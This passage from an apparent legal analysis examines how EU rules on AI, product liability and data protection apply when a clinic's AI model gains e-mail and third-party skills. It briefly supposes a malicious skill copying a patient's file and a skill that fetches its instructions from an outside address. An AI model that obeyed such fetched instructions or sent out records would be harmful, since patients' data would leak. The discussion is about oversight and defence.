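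The Act requires firms that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information needed for compliance. It exempts people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, which will include many skill developers. The exemption protects volunteers from obligations to companies they have never met, but it leaves a company that installs a free skill to find out for itself what the skill does.

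These rules assign duties before any harm occurs. Compensation depends on other laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after its release. They can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These provisions partly address the concern of Dyrkolbotn and colleagues that an agent's bad decision would no longer count as evidence of a defect.

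The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but a breach of privacy alone is not enough for a claim. If the clinic's assistant sends a patient's file to a stranger, the patient would rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The clinic decides why and how it uses patients' records, so it is liable for harm from unlawful disclosure unless it proves it was in no way responsible. A firm that handles the records for the clinic is liable if it breaks its own duties under the regulation or disregards the clinic's lawful instructions.

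The clinic could try to recover its losses from whoever caused the disclosure. If the vendor's e-mail function attached the wrong file, the clinic would have a strong case against the vendor. If a malicious skill copied the file, the clinic would most obviously sue the skill's author, who might be anonymous. If a staff member installed the skill without permission, the clinic would usually still be liable to the patient. Its contract with the vendor should therefore specify which extensions the vendor supports and who must test them.

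### The clinic's e-mail under these rules

Suppose the clinic is in the EU. An assistant that drafts letters and books appointments is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, provided that it isn't a medical device and doesn't sort emergency patients by urgency. Adding e-mail would not change that, because the classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, and e-mail changes only how the assistant achieves it. Although the assistant could then send every record to strangers, the AI Act would require no new conformity assessment, even after 2027.

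A less alarming extension could have a greater legal effect. If the assistant began deciding which laboratory results called for treatment that night, it might become a medical device. Having the laboratory's own system trigger a fixed message to the doctor on call avoids this, because the assistant makes no medical judgement.

Data protection law is more likely to require a review before the assistant is given e-mail. If the clinic had to assess the risks to patients' data before introducing the assistant, the GDPR also requires a review when those risks change. Letting the assistant send records outside the building changes them. The clinic would carry out the review itself and would not normally need a regulator's approval.

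If the assistant did need approval, the choice of regime would make a large difference. In a plan like the FDA's, the vendor could describe the fixed reminder function precisely, including the source of the address, the wording of the message and the tests it must pass. It could hardly do so for general e-mail, because the model chooses the recipients and contents. Under a rule like the one for vehicles, the vendor would have to record both as new functions. It would also have to take general e-mail back to the authority, because that function removes the protection the original approval relied on.

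The clinic can adopt a stricter rule than the law requires. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to keep an inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The clinic could require fresh approval whenever an extension adds an entry to that inventory or removes a human check. A new letter template would do neither, so it would need only routine tests. A letter-writing skill that fetches its instructions from an outside address would add a connected system, so it would need approval even if its description mentioned only letters.
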